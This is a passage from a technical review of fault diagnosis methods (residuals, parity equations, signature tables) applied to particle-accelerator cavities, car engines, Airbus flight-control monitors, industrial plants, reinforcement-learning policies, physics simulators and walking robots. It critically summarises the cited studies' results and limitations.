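The team then applied a likelihood ratio test to the average residual over a short window. The standard formula for the threshold assumes noise with a bell-shaped distribution, which theirs did not have, so they set the threshold at 10.8, just high enough to avoid false alarms on their healthy pulses. The recordings also did not include the electron beam, which draws energy from the cavity, so the team treated it as a disturbance that repeats in every pulse and subtracted the average residual.

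Different events left clearly different traces:

| Event | Type of change | What the test showed |
|---|---|---|
| Quench | Dynamics | A bell-shaped hump that starts during the decay and moves earlier with each pulse |
| Operators moved the antenna that feeds in power | Dynamics | Fairly flat at first, then one step up when the field levels off and another when the decay begins |
| Burst of stray electrons | Dynamics | An extremely high value, about ten times higher in the affected cavity than in any other |
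| Corrupted data | Observation | The same distorted signals in every cavity of the module |
| Detuning | Dynamics | A slow rise that stays below the threshold |

A quench and a moved antenna both change ω, but a quench develops during a pulse, while the antenna has usually moved before the pulse begins. An engineer can therefore tell them apart with a single residual by keeping its full time series. The corrupted data also violated a simpler rule, that the field in the cavity must equal the sum of the incoming and reflected waves. No physical fault can violate this rule, so the error had to be in the measurements.

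This is good evidence that signatures remain visible in a real machine. It does not give an error rate for diagnosis, because Eichler and colleagues interpreted the traces themselves after the events and left automatic classification for future work.

### A petrol engine with seven sensors

For a car engine, Ng, Frisk and Krysander (2020), in *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation*, worked out a complete signature table. They simulated a turbocharged engine during a standard driving cycle and injected eleven faults, one at a time. Each of its seven sensors had one residual, the difference between its reading and a model's prediction. These residuals gave the following signatures:

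| Fault | Residuals that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Air leak before the compressor | Air flow |
| Faulty air-flow sensor | Air flow |
| Air leak after the compressor | All seven |
| Intake valve timing stuck | All seven |
| Air leak before the throttle | Three pressures and air flow |
| Air leak after the throttle | Three pressures and air flow |
| Pressure loss in the air filter | Three pressures, air flow and compressor temperature |
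| Faulty throttle actuator | None |
| Any of three other faulty sensors | Only that sensor's residual |

In three pairs of faults, the two faults look identical. The first pair is the familiar case of a dynamics change being confused with an observation change, since less air may be flowing through the engine or the sensor may be measuring the flow incorrectly.

The researchers created new residuals by combining the existing sensor readings differently, without adding sensors. Suppose a command drives one quantity, which drives a second, and each has a sensor. If the model predicts both readings from the command, an actuator fault triggers both residuals. A third residual can compare the second reading with a prediction based on the first reading instead of the command, so an actuator fault does not affect it. The signatures are (1,1,0) for the actuator, (1,0,1) for the first sensor and (0,1,1)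 for the second.

Seven sensors allow 441 additional residuals of this type, from which a search program selected 14. With all 21 residuals, every fault sets off at least one alarm and no two faults have the same signature. Two of the new residuals use the air-flow reading to predict a pressure further along. The faulty sensor set off their alarms and the leak did not, which finally distinguishes the two faults.

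Ng and colleagues nevertheless count only five faults as isolated, up from one, because in their table only these five have signatures that cannot match another fault's when some alarms fail to go off. This is the idea behind strong isolation. The air-flow sensor is not among the five, because a sensor fault too small to set off the two new residuals can look exactly like the leak. The leak after the compressor and the stuck valve timing differ in only one of the 21 residuals. The one fault counted as isolated at the start was the throttle fault, whose signature was unique only because it set off no alarms.

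Good residuals are also harder to find in larger models. Zogopoulos Papaliakos and Kyriakopoulos (2017) studied a small fixed-wing drone in *On the Selection of Calculable Residual Generators for UAV Fault Diagnosis*. They note that a model detailed enough to cover individual components has hundreds of equations, and that the number of candidate equation sets grows exponentially with the redundancy. Some candidates are useless in practice, for example because they require solving an equation that has no unique solution.

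### Monitors in certified aircraft

Very few of these methods have reached commercial aircraft. In *Turning model-based FDIR theory into practice for aerospace and flight-critical systems*, Zolghadri (2017) found few real applications beyond the Kalman filters used for navigation. One exception is a model-based monitor developed with Airbus, which was certified for the A350 and has been flying since January 2015.

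*A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft* (Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2023) explains the fault that such monitors on the A350 and A380 are designed to detect. A broken electronic component can add an oscillating signal to the loop that moves a control surface, such as an elevator. The aircraft's structure has to withstand any oscillation that goes undetected, so a more sensitive monitor allows a lighter aircraft. The A380's monitor compares the surface's movement with that predicted by a model, and raises an alarm if the difference between them, called the residual, oscillates enough times within a sliding window.

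These monitors do little to isolate the fault. The oscillation can start in the current sent to the actuator or in the sensor that measures the position of the actuator's rod. Keijzer and colleagues show that their detector cannot distinguish the two, because it receives only the desired and measured positions of the control surface. This hardly matters in flight, since both faults are in the same actuator. The actuator counts as faulty until someone inspects it, but the mechanic would still need to know which part to replace.

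Avoiding false alarms is a much stricter requirement. The detector that Keijzer's team proposed raised no false alarms in 96,000 simulations or in almost two hours of recorded flight. For oscillations faster than 3 Hz, it also found faults half to a third the size of the smallest that the A380's method could reliably detect. But the flight recordings contained no faults, so its detection rate comes entirely from simulations.

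Zolghadri also describes a monitor that had reached tests on Airbus equipment but not certification. It repeatedly fits the equation

y(k) = a·y(k−1) + b·u(k−d)

where u is the commanded position of a control surface, y is its measured position and d is a delay. If the surface runs away, it no longer follows the command, and the estimate of b falls to zero. The estimate means little while the command stays constant, so a separate test checks whether the signals vary enough and can pause the fitting. In tests with recorded A350 and A380 flights, the monitor found every runaway in time and gave no false alarms.

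Zolghadri warns that good average performance is not enough for such systems, because what matters is how they behave in rare and extreme situations. This standard is hard for learned models to meet, since their training data is least likely to include those situations.

### Parity equations from recordings

When nobody has written down a machine's equations, engineers can calculate parity equations directly from recordings of healthy operation. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the theory for linear systems. The first step is to cut the recording into short overlapping windows and write each one as a column of numbers, with the commands above the readings.

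For the example plant, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) with one sensor, a two-step window gives the column

(u(t−1), u(t), y(t−1), y(t))

The two commands and the first reading can take any values, but they determine the last reading. The columns therefore fill only three of the four available dimensions. The direction they never enter is (−1, 0, −0.9, 1), and multiplying a healthy window by it gives

y(t) − 0.9y(t−1) − u(t−1) = 0

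This is the second residual in the plant's signature table, obtained without knowing the number 0.9 in advance. Singular value decomposition finds such directions automatically. Noise spreads the columns slightly into every dimension, so the method picks the directions in which they spread least. To test a new window, the program measures its distance from the space that healthy windows fill.

The recording must contain sufficiently varied commands. If the policy u = −0.82y always controls the plant, every window is a multiple of the same column, and three directions look like parity equations instead of one. Combining them gives u + 0.82y = 0, which describes the policy. A new policy would violate this relation, and the violation would look like a fault in the plant even though the plant had not changed.

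Li and colleagues use the method to detect faults. A single distance does not locate the fault, but leaving out signals can help to locate it. In the plant with two sensors, columns that contain only the commands and the first sensor's readings give a residual that the second sensor cannot affect. Using the second sensor's readings instead gives a residual that the first sensor cannot affect, and columns that contain only the two sensors' readings give their difference. The first three rows of the five-residual table can therefore be computed from data alone. Separating two leaks in the same engine would require more knowledge of how the parts are connected.

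### Neural networks arranged like the plant

That knowledge can be quite rough. In *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, Jung (2019) used only a list of which variables appear in which equations. The test system was a simulation of two water tanks, the first draining into the second. Four sensors measured the level and outflow of each tank. Jung took seven sets of equations, each with enough redundancy for a residual, and trained a neural network to replace the unknown formulas in each set. All the training data came from healthy operation.

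When a residual raises an alarm, the fault should be in one of the equations it represents. If several do, it should be in an equation they share. Jung tried two faults that the networks had never encountered:

| Fault | Clear alarms | Equations they share | Weak or missing alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak in the first tank | Residuals 5 and 6 | Water balance of the first tank, its outflow sensor | Residual 7 should have reacted but did not |
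| Clogged outlet of the second tank | Residuals 1 and 4 | Outflow of the second tank, its level sensor | Residual 3 reacted only briefly |

Both times, the two candidates were the true location and a sensor, and the alarm that was weak or missing would have ruled out the sensor. Jung suspects that the network behind residual 7 was too inaccurate to reveal the leak. Accuracy therefore affects whether an alarm goes off, but the alarm's meaning depends on which equations the network represents.

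Residual 6 shows how easily a network can lose this meaning. Its network predicts the first tank's level from the inflow and the measured outflow. Jung deliberately added the previous estimate of the level to the network's output instead of using it as an input. With that input, the network could have learned how the level determines the outflow, and a clogged pipe, which this residual is supposed to ignore, might have triggered it. An extra input might improve the predictions but make the residual less useful for isolating faults.

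The study covers only two faults in a small simulation, and Jung compared the residuals' distributions instead of using automatic alarms. It shows that the approach can work but doesn't establish how often it does.

### LaplaceDiag

Niggemann (2026), in *LaplaceDiag*, builds the necessary structure into a single network. The method starts with a neural network called LaplaceNet, which predicts a short sequence of sensor readings Y as

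Y = b(h) + GU

The first term, b(h), is a nonlinear prediction of how the readings would continue given the recent history h. U contains the actuator values during the predicted period, and the matrix G describes how each actuator affects each reading. After training on healthy recordings, b stays fixed.

Diagnosis then takes four steps:

1. Subtract b(h) from the measured readings, leaving the part that the actuators should explain.
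2. Fit a new matrix to this remainder by linear least squares, using a recent block of data.
3. Compare it with a reference matrix, which the same procedure produced from separate healthy recordings.
4. Name the actuators whose effects have changed by more than they do in healthy operation.

The score for an actuator is the average of (θ − θ₀)²/(v + v₀) over its entries in the matrix, where θ and θ₀ are an entry's current and healthy values, and v and v₀ are their estimated variances. A change therefore counts for less when the estimates are more uncertain. To set the alarm level, Niggemann takes the highest score in each healthy calibration recording. With B recordings, a new score that exceeds all the maxima has a rank of 1/(B+1), so a false-alarm target of 5% requires at least 19 recordings.

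The method can also return "not determined" if there are too few calibration recordings, or if the actuator values hardly vary or always vary together, because the data then cannot separate their effects. "No detected change" instead means the method had enough information and no score was high enough.

The first test used a simulated plant with two pumps and three tank-level sensors. Niggemann varied the pump commands independently and reduced the effectiveness of one pump by 40% or 60%, which produced 120 faulty recordings. The comparison methods use projection. They take the error of a healthy model's prediction and check how well a change in each pump's known effect would explain it, either one pump at a time (separate projection) or both together (joint projection). One of them uses an LSTM, a common type of recurrent neural network. These were the diagnoses 20 minutes after each fault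 began:

| Method | Only the faulty pump | Both pumps | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaplaceDiag | 113 | 2 | 5 |
| Joint projection with LaplaceNet | 89 | 28 | 3 |
| Joint projection with the LSTM | 57 | 63 | 0 |

A variant of LaplaceDiag with a refitted history model also named the right pump in 113 recordings, while separate projection using the same model did so in 70. No method named only the wrong pump.

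The LSTM predicted healthy water levels more accurately than LaplaceNet, with a typical error of 0.57 to 0.68 mm compared with 0.91 to 1.45 mm. But under the same joint projection, LaplaceNet identified 32 more faulty pumps than the LSTM. Re-estimating the effects instead of projecting added another 24 correct diagnoses with the same network and data.

A likely explanation is that past water levels carry much of the information needed to predict the next ones, so a network can predict well without representing each pump's effect accurately. In an extreme case, the example plant under a fixed policy, two models predicted equally well but their estimates of the actuator's strength differed by a factor of two. A learned model is therefore useful for diagnosis only if its structure keeps the effects of different parts separate, which low prediction error does not guarantee.

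### A chemical plant under feedback

The second test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with feedback controllers. Niggemann evaluated three trained models on 83 runs for each condition, giving 249 results that are not fully independent. The comparison also included VARX, a linear model that predicts readings from past readings and commands.

| Method | Feed-pressure loss: correct actuator | Cooling-valve fault: correct actuator | Healthy recordings with a false alarm |
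|---|---|---|---|
| LaplaceDiag | 248 | 249 | 9 |
| Projection with LaplaceNet | 249 | 60 | 8 |
| Projection with the LSTM | 157 | 93 | 5 |
| Projection with VARX | 249 | 204 | 21 |

For the cooling valve, projection with LaplaceNet did even worse than projection with the LSTM, and the simple linear model outperformed both. The large improvement came from using LaplaceNet's structure to re-estimate the actuator effects, not from the structure alone.

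A diagnosis can also count as correct here without naming the cause. When the feed pressure drops, the controller compensates by adjusting a valve, and LaplaceDiag names that valve instead of the pressure loss. This directs the engineer to the right pipe but not to the faulty part. Each estimate needs 19.2 hours of data, so the test does not show how well the method would work soon after a fault.

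### Sensor faults and steady commands

Niggemann warns that sensor errors can imitate changes in actuator effects, but this hardly happened in the pump test. With a constant offset in either of two sensors, LaplaceDiag raised an alarm in only 1 of 30 recordings, the same rate as in healthy operation, while VARX detected all 30. The two methods could therefore be used together, since a pump fault is less likely if VARX raises an alarm and LaplaceDiag does not. This would still not distinguish a sensor offset from a leak, because VARX detected every leak and LaplaceDiag only 7 of 30.

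Other versions of the method may react to constant sensor offsets, though. The pump test subtracted the average of each window, which removes a constant offset, but the chemical-plant test subtracted fixed averages from healthy operation, which would not remove an offset that appeared later. A sensor with the wrong scale is harder to rule out, because it changes how strongly every actuator seems to affect its reading. In principle, this would alter a row of the matrix, while a weak pump would alter a column. The distinction might be less clear in practice, because LaplaceDiag scores only the columns and the faulty readings would also disturb b(h).

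In the pump test, too, none of the final checks returned "not determined", which is unsurprising because the commands varied independently. A deployed policy may hold its commands steady or always change them together, and the method would then need to detect that it has too little information for a diagnosis. Even when the commands vary, feedback may bias the diagnosis, and the method's checks cannot rule this out.

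## Tests on simulated control agents with injected faults

In the pump and chemical-plant tests, the experimenter or a conventional controller chose the commands. A frozen policy gives engineers extra evidence, because they can run an exact copy of it on a computer and compare the real run with the one that should have happened.

### Replaying a run under each suspected fault

*Diagnosing Non-Intermittent Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Policy Executions* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2024) makes this comparison with a simulator of the healthy system. The policy and the simulator must both be deterministic, so that the same starting state always leads to the same run. The record of the real run may be missing states for some steps.

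WFMa, the simpler of the two algorithms, replays the healthy run from the recorded starting state until a simulated state differs from the recorded one. It then returns all the steps from the last match to this mismatch as possible times of the first failure, but doesn't identify what failed.

The other algorithm, SFMa, also needs a list of candidate faults. Each candidate replaces certain actions with others, so that a command to accelerate left might, for example, do nothing. For every candidate and every step, the program

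1. computes the policy's action in the simulated state,
2. replaces that action if the candidate fault affects it,
3. simulates the next state, and
4. discards the candidate if the record shows a different state for this step.

It stops when only one candidate is left or when the record ends.

Natan and his co-authors illustrate both algorithms with MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a car between two hills has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb the one on the right. In the healthy run, the car accelerates right for three steps, does nothing for two, accelerates left for three and then right for two. There are three candidate faults:

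| Candidate | "Left" becomes | "Nothing" becomes | "Right" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault 1 | Nothing | Nothing | Right |
| Fault 2 | Left | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fault 3 | Right | Nothing | Right |

Suppose the car has fault 1, and the record contains only the states at steps 0, 5, 7 and 10. The car first fails to accelerate left at step 6, so state 5 matches the healthy replay but state 7 does not, and WFMa returns steps 5, 6 and 7. SFMa discards fault 2 at step 5, because that fault would already have changed the first action. Faults 1 and 3 produce the same run until the car tries to accelerate left, so SFMa can't rule out fault 3 until state 7.

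SFMa stops when one candidate remains, without checking it against the rest of the record, so it can return a candidate that doesn't fit. This qualifies Natan and colleagues' proof that the algorithm returns every candidate that fits the record and no others. If the list had contained only faults 2 and 3, state 5 would have eliminated fault 2, and the algorithm would have returned fault 3 even though state 7 contradicts it. Checking the whole record would fix this, and an empty result would then correctly indicate that the cause is not on the list. The early stop is especially risky with sensor faults. If a sensor fails halfway through a run, data from the healthy first half can eliminate all but one candidate, and the algorithm may return that one before anything has gone wrong.

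The experiments covered MountainCar and three other standard problems, with up to ten candidate faults each, and measured only running time. SFMa's running time grew in proportion to the number of candidates. Both algorithms ran up to 6.5 times faster when the record contained more states, since they found mismatches sooner. In these deterministic problems the true fault always survives if it is on the list, so the main question about accuracy is how often wrong candidates survive with it, which the experiments did not measure. Intermittent faults would be much harder to diagnose, because if each of *n* actions may or may not have failed, there are 2ⁿ possible histories to consider.

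The benchmark that Natan and colleagues published in 2026 includes such intermittent faults. It covers seven environments, three of which (FrozenLake, Breakout and Pong) have partly random outcomes. Each environment has ten faults, except CartPole, whose two actions allow only three. There are apparently 1,000 recorded runs per fault. A single mismatch proves little in a random environment, so the team defines a score between 0 and 1 for how well a record fits the policy and the simulator. Diagnosis begins when the score falls to a chosen threshold. The team has not yet tested any diagnostic algorithm on the benchmark.

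Every injected fault in both studies remaps actions, so each is a dynamics change in the sense used here. The team takes a score of zero to mean that at least one action has failed, but a biased sensor could produce the same score. Sensor faults would be easy to add to SFMa's list. The program would alter each simulated state before giving it to the policy and comparing it with the record. If a sensor fault and a dynamics fault had exactly the same effect on the record, both would remain possible explanations, as the relabelling proof implies, but few sensor faults are likely to have exactly the same effect as a simple action swap. This method could not test for a reward change unless the record included rewards.

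### Checking a simulator against physical laws

Replay also fails if the simulator is wrong. An incorrect mass in the simulator could rule out the true fault or make a healthy agent look broken. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) looks for such mistakes by checking whether the simulator satisfies equations required by the laws of physics. The paper's fault tests don't use a trained policy.

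The main example is Acrobot, which consists of two rods hanging end to end, with a motor at the joint between them. The observation contains the cosine and sine of each joint's angle (c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂) and the two angular velocities (ω₁, ω₂). With the motor off, a correct simulation satisfies three equations:

- c₁² + s₁² = 1
- c₂² + s₂² = 1
- 1.75ω₁² + 0.5c₂ω₁² + 1.25ω₁ω₂ + 0.5c₂ω₁ω₂ + 0.625ω₂² − 14.7c₁ − 4.9c₁c₂ + 4.9s₁s₂ = constant

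The last one is the conservation of energy, and its coefficients follow from the rods' masses and dimensions and from gravity.

The first stage, called screening, computes a residual for each equation. For the energy, this is how much the left side varies during a run. The program compares the residuals of eight runs of the suspect simulator with those of eight healthy runs. To judge whether a difference could be chance, it tries all 12,870 ways of dividing the sixteen runs into two groups of eight. The eleven faults injected into Acrobot have these signatures:

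| Fault | First angle's equation | Second angle's equation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mass, length, centre of mass, inertia or gravity (five faults) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing term in the equations of motion, or a constant extra torque | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cruder numerical method, or larger time steps | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c₁ reads 2% too high | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s₁ and c₂ swapped | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Another four faults affected Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. It has five equations, two of which relate the fingertip's position to the joint angles. Without measurement noise, screening flagged all fifteen faults, identified exactly the right equations each time, and raised no alarm on two healthy systems.

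Nine of the Acrobot faults violate only the energy equation, so knowing which equation is violated does not always identify the fault. But the signatures do separate the two observation faults from the rest. The equations for the angles make this possible because they hold by definition, whatever the rods weigh. Chow recommended this type of relation.

Other observation faults would pass these checks. If an angle sensor reads five degrees too high, the simulator reports the cosine and sine of the wrong angle, and their squares still add up to 1. Only the energy equation would fail, as it would if the mass were wrong.

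Faulty velocity sensors can have exactly the same effect on the energy equation as a change in gravity. Every velocity term in the energy contains a product of two velocities, so if both readings are *k* times too large, the equation still holds with gravity multiplied by *k*². One of the injected faults was a gravity of 9.81 instead of 9.8, and two velocity sensors that read 0.05% too high would produce the same result. Checking the velocity readings against the rate of change of the angle could separate these two causes, because the two quantities are equal by definition.

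### From the violated law to the wrong number

The second stage, attribution, is meant to identify which physical constant is wrong. It searches for a polynomial in the six observed quantities that stays constant during each run of the faulty system. Some polynomials are trivially constant, such as ω₁(c₁² + s₁² − 1), which is always zero. The program removes all 14 independent expressions of this kind, and the best remaining polynomial should be the energy of the faulty system.

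The program then fits the energy formula to this polynomial, letting one constant vary at a time. It reports a constant only if changing that constant gives a good fit, no other constant fits nearly as well, and the fitted value differs from the specified value. For instance, when the second rod's mass was 1.3 instead of 1.0, the program returned 1.3.

Without noise, the method identified the right constant for all seven faults that involved only one, with errors of about one part in ten million. For seven others, it correctly found that no single constant could explain the data. The remaining fault was an offset in Reacher's observations, which violates an equation that has no constants, so attribution did not apply. Being able to rule out every single-constant explanation is useful because fitting a known formula directly would always return a best value, even if the real fault was a missing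 term. This would not help with the two velocity sensors, though, because a different value of gravity explains their readings perfectly.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in the observations made attribution much less useful:

| | No noise | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that screening detected (of 15) | 15 | 12 |
| Faults that screening localised (of 15) | 15 | 12 |
| Wrong constants that attribution named (of 7) | 7 | 2 |

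Both remaining attributions were for Reacher, whose equations hold at every instant. Energy is less robust to noise because the program has to measure how it varies over time, and noise adds to that variation. For Acrobot, attribution fails completely at a noise level of 0.00001. Screening tolerates more noise, but at a level of 0.001 the smallest detectable error was 3% for Acrobot's gravity and 10% for its second mass, compared with 0.1% for the length of one of Reacher's links. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael therefore recommend attribution only for simulators, not for records from real hardware.

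### Why the equations matter more than the test

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also compared screening with standard two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of measurements come from the same distribution. Three such tests, applied to the raw observations, detected 10 to 12 of the 15 faults. All three also gave a false alarm for a healthy Acrobot that started from different positions. None could identify a violated equation, because the tests do not use equations.

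This comparison favours screening, which received extra knowledge. The researchers therefore gave the residuals to one of the standard tests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and it localised 14 of the 15 faults. It missed the other because one residual was constant in both systems and the test discarded it. Almost all of screening's advantage therefore came from the reference equations rather than the choice of statistical test.

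The equations did not need to be exact either. With errors of up to about 0.01% in every coefficient, screening still localised 14 or 15 faults. It localised 9 to 13 with errors of 1%, and only 3 to 5 with errors of 10%. Inaccurate equations never caused a false alarm in these tests, probably because the program compares each residual with its value in a healthy system instead of with zero. An engineer with a healthy system for comparison can therefore tolerate some errors in the model, but will miss some faults.

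Detection alone requires even less knowledge. When both simulators started from identical conditions, subtracting one set of observations from the other revealed all fifteen faults with or without noise, including the three that screening missed. But a wrong constant soon affects every observed quantity, so this comparison does little to identify the cause.

### An audit of published simulators

In all these tests, the researchers knew which faults they had injected. They also compared 350 pairs of published versions of eleven environments to see whether the simulated physics had changed between releases, and found that it had not. In 275 pairs, the outputs were identical to the last digit. In thirteen pairs, all simulating a double pendulum, the outputs differed by at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step but later diverged widely. Because a double pendulum is chaotic, this rounding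 difference grew about tenfold every 30 to 40 steps. Someone who compared only the ends of the runs would have wrongly concluded that the dynamics had changed substantially.

The audit did find one real observation fault. Reacher's observation combines the new joint angles with a fingertip position from an intermediate stage of the calculation, so the two describe slightly different moments. The resulting error is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, too small to affect any agent's score. Adding one function call to refresh the position reduced the error to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, which confirmed the diagnosis. The fault was noticeable because one equation was off by far more than the others, which an overall error score would probably have hidden.

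The audit also showed that long simulation time steps can severely limit the method. The published version of Acrobot uses steps of 0.2 seconds, which cause numerical errors that make the energy drift even without a fault. At that setting, screening could not localise a 30% error in a mass or length. With steps of 0.05 seconds, it localised errors of 0.1%. The fault tests had used the researchers' own version of Acrobot, with steps of 0.005 seconds.

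### Faulty sensors on a walking robot

Legged robots rarely obey such simple laws, because their motors add energy and their feet lose it to the ground. The search for invariants found nothing usable for two simulated legged robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the regular behaviour of the policy itself. A frozen policy controls a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2. When the robot's gyroscope wrongly reports an extra 0.3 radians per second of rotation, the robot fails to walk in all 16 trials.

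The researchers do not look inside the policy. They fit a simpler model, a surrogate, to its recorded inputs and actions. For each of the robot's 12 joints, the surrogate predicts

action = regular gait + correction

The gait depends on the phase of the stride and the commanded speed. The correction is a baseline plus one contribution from each of 57 inputs. Each contribution is the input's reading times a coefficient that varies with the phase. Because the contributions add up, the engineer can see how much each sensor adds to a correction.

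To diagnose a fault, the program divides the stride into 20 phases and compares every correction with its healthy average for that phase. It flags corrections that differ by more than two standard deviations. A sensor's score rises when its contribution pushes a flagged correction further from normal and falls when it pulls the correction back. The program then selects the sensor with the highest score from the 34 candidate sensors. When the sensor for one thigh joint was offset by 0.3, for example, it accounted for 49% of the abnormal correction.

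The program then corrects the suspect reading before it reaches the policy. If the reading normally varies a lot during a stride, the program replaces it with the healthy average for the current phase of the stride. Otherwise, it estimates a constant bias and subtracts it. For the thigh sensor, this raised the number of successful walks from 3 of 16 to all 16.

The full test compared several ways of choosing the sensor. Diagnosis covered 37 faults, and repair covered 20 of them, each in 32 new trials:

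| Way of choosing the sensor | Right sensor (of 37 faults) | Successful walks (of 640) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 |
| Structured surrogate | 27 | 429 |
| Gradients of the policy | 33 | 408 |
| Boosted trees with SHAP | 5 | 277 |
| Most unusual reading | 8 | 248 |
| Correct sensor supplied by the researchers | 37 | 451 |

The gradient method, which requires access to the policy's internals, combines how unusual a reading is with how strongly the policy's actions respond to it. Its lead over the surrogate, 33 to 27, may be due to chance (p = 0.11). More walks succeeded with the surrogate, which is possible because repair covered only about half of the faults and some sensors matter more for walking than others.

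Boosted trees are a common type of prediction model, and SHAP divides each of their predictions among the inputs using Shapley values. The trees predicted the policy's healthy actions as well as the surrogate did, explaining 97.64% of the variance compared with 97.66%. Yet they found only 5 faulty sensors, and repairs based on them were not significantly better than no repair. Similarly, the more accurate network in Niggemann's pump test was worse at diagnosis. Comparing the trees with the surrogate does not show why the trees did worse, because the two models also flagged different moments as abnormal.

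Looking for the most unusual reading was hardly better, probably because a fault in one sensor disturbs the whole gait and makes many healthy sensors give unusual readings. Repairing the wrong sensor can do harm, and this method led to fewer successful walks than no repair.

Ziegler and colleagues chose 10 of the 37 faults partly because an early version of their method did well on them. The final version found 8 of those 10 and 19 of the other 27, so the selection inflated the overall rate only slightly. It had a larger effect on the repair results, where successful walks rose from 92 to 219 out of 288 for the selected faults, but only from 167 to 210 out of 352 for the rest.

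When the program also had to detect the fault during the walk, the robot walked successfully in 382 of the 640 trials. The program raised an alarm in 454 of the 640, usually after about 5.5 seconds, the earliest it could, and in none of 64 healthy trials. On two other robots, the Go1 and the ANYmal C, newly fitted surrogates found the right sensor for 6 and 8 of 13 faults, respectively. Repairs still helped, but the gradient method now did better, with 602 successful walks out of 704 compared with 570.

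All of this assumes that a sensor is at fault. The surrogate models only how the policy responds to its inputs, not the robot itself. A gyroscope that wrongly reports a turn produces the same input as one that correctly reports it, so both get the same score. If a weak motor or a slippery floor made the robot turn, the program could identify the gyroscope as faulty and overwrite a correct reading. The healthy trials included brief pushes, which caused no alarms, but the researchers did not test lasting changes in the dynamics. Distinguishing a false reading from a real turn would require a check on the physics, such as comparing the measured turn with the movement of the legs.

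### Sensor noise and actuator noise

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, who tested alarms on the simulated two-legged runner, had earlier tried to separate observation changes from dynamics changes. In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning* (Reid, Hafez and Nazeri, 2025), they measure how strongly states, actions and next states depend on each other. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a state S and an action A it is

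I(S; A) = H(S) + H(A) − H(S, A)

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The program estimates it by dividing the possible values into cells and counting how often each combination occurs.

The agent was a simulated robot arm that had learned to reach for a target. After training, the researchers froze the policy and ran it for 20,000 steps. Halfway through, they began adding random noise with a variance of 0.1, either to the observations or to the actions. These were the changes, in bits:

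| Mutual information between | Noisy actions | Noisy observations |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | +0.003 | −0.058 |
| Action and next state | −0.177 | −0.668 |
| State and action together, and next state | −0.119 | −0.589 |
| State and next state | −0.80 | −1.83 |

Reid and colleagues conclude that sensor faults reduce all four quantities, while actuator faults leave the link between state and action intact. This makes sense because motor noise takes effect only after the policy has chosen its action.

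The evidence for this diagnosis is thin, however. The size of the drops cannot identify the cause, because raising the variance of the action noise to 1.0 increased the drop in the last row from 0.80 to 1.32 bits. The diagnosis therefore rests mainly on the first row, where the drop of 0.058 bits is only about 2% of the 2.83 bits the agent had reached by the end of training. The figures come from one representative run. The researchers say four runs looked similar but do not calculate how often the pattern would give the right diagnosis.

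It also matters whether the log records the true state or the sensor readings. A frozen policy responds to a reading in the same way whether it is right or wrong, so sensor noise can directly weaken the link between state and action only if the log contains the true state. A simulator can supply the true state, but a deployed robot usually cannot. If the log contains the noisy readings, the link changes only because the agent ends up in different situations, and noisy actions can have that effect too.

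Random noise is also an unusually favourable kind of sensor fault for this method. Reversibly relabelling one of the quantities does not change their mutual information, so a constant bias, a wrong scale or two swapped channels would have no direct effect on any row of the table. These faults could still affect the table indirectly by changing the agent's behaviour, but so could a change in dynamics.

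### The causes in competition

The four designs tested very different sets of suspects:

| Study | Observation changes injected | Dynamics changes injected | Could the method name either type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natan and colleagues | None | All faults | No, every candidate was an altered action |
| Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael | 4 | 11 | Yes, if the observation fault violated an equation that holds by definition |
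| Ziegler and colleagues | All 37 faults | Only brief pushes | No, every candidate was a sensor |
| Reid and colleagues | Random noise | Random noise in the actions | Yes, in the reported run |

Only the invariant and mutual-information studies required a method to distinguish observation faults from dynamics faults, and only the mutual-information study did so with a trained policy in control. The success rates for replay and for the walking robot apply only when an engineer already knows which type of fault to look for. Including more types of disturbance does not by itself test diagnosis. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), for example, includes both sensor malfunctions and disturbed dynamics, but it tests whether a method detects unfamiliar conditions, not whether it identifies their cause.

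None of the four studies changed the reward or replaced the policy. A software update could make a run differ from its replay, just as a broken motor would. A reward change would not affect any of the four methods, since none uses the reward.

Faults in the reward are easier to study during training, when they can alter the policy. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) injected reward errors and other kinds of fault into the data passed between the environment and the training program. In 888 of 900 runs, the final weights differed from those of a fault-free run with the same random seed. A policy can therefore be flawed before it is deployed, and a replay that uses the same policy as its healthy reference would reproduce the flaw without any mismatch.

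## Tests on learned world models with many dimensions

The program that diagnosed the walking robot chose among 34 sensors, each of which an engineer could check or replace. A camera image has thousands of pixels, none of which corresponds to a part, and nobody can write parity equations for them by hand. Engineers can instead train a world model, a neural network that predicts the next image from past images and actions. Many of these models predict a latent vector, a list of numbers that represents the image in compressed form. The difference between the predicted and actual vectors can serve as a residual. But this residual has hundreds of components, the model's own errors affect all of them, and training does not tie any component to a particular fault.

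### One alarm for every kind of change

The simplest approach reduces all the errors to a single number. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, does this with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. At each step, the model estimates the latent state twice, once before it receives the new observation and once after. The dynamics loss measures how far apart the two estimates are.

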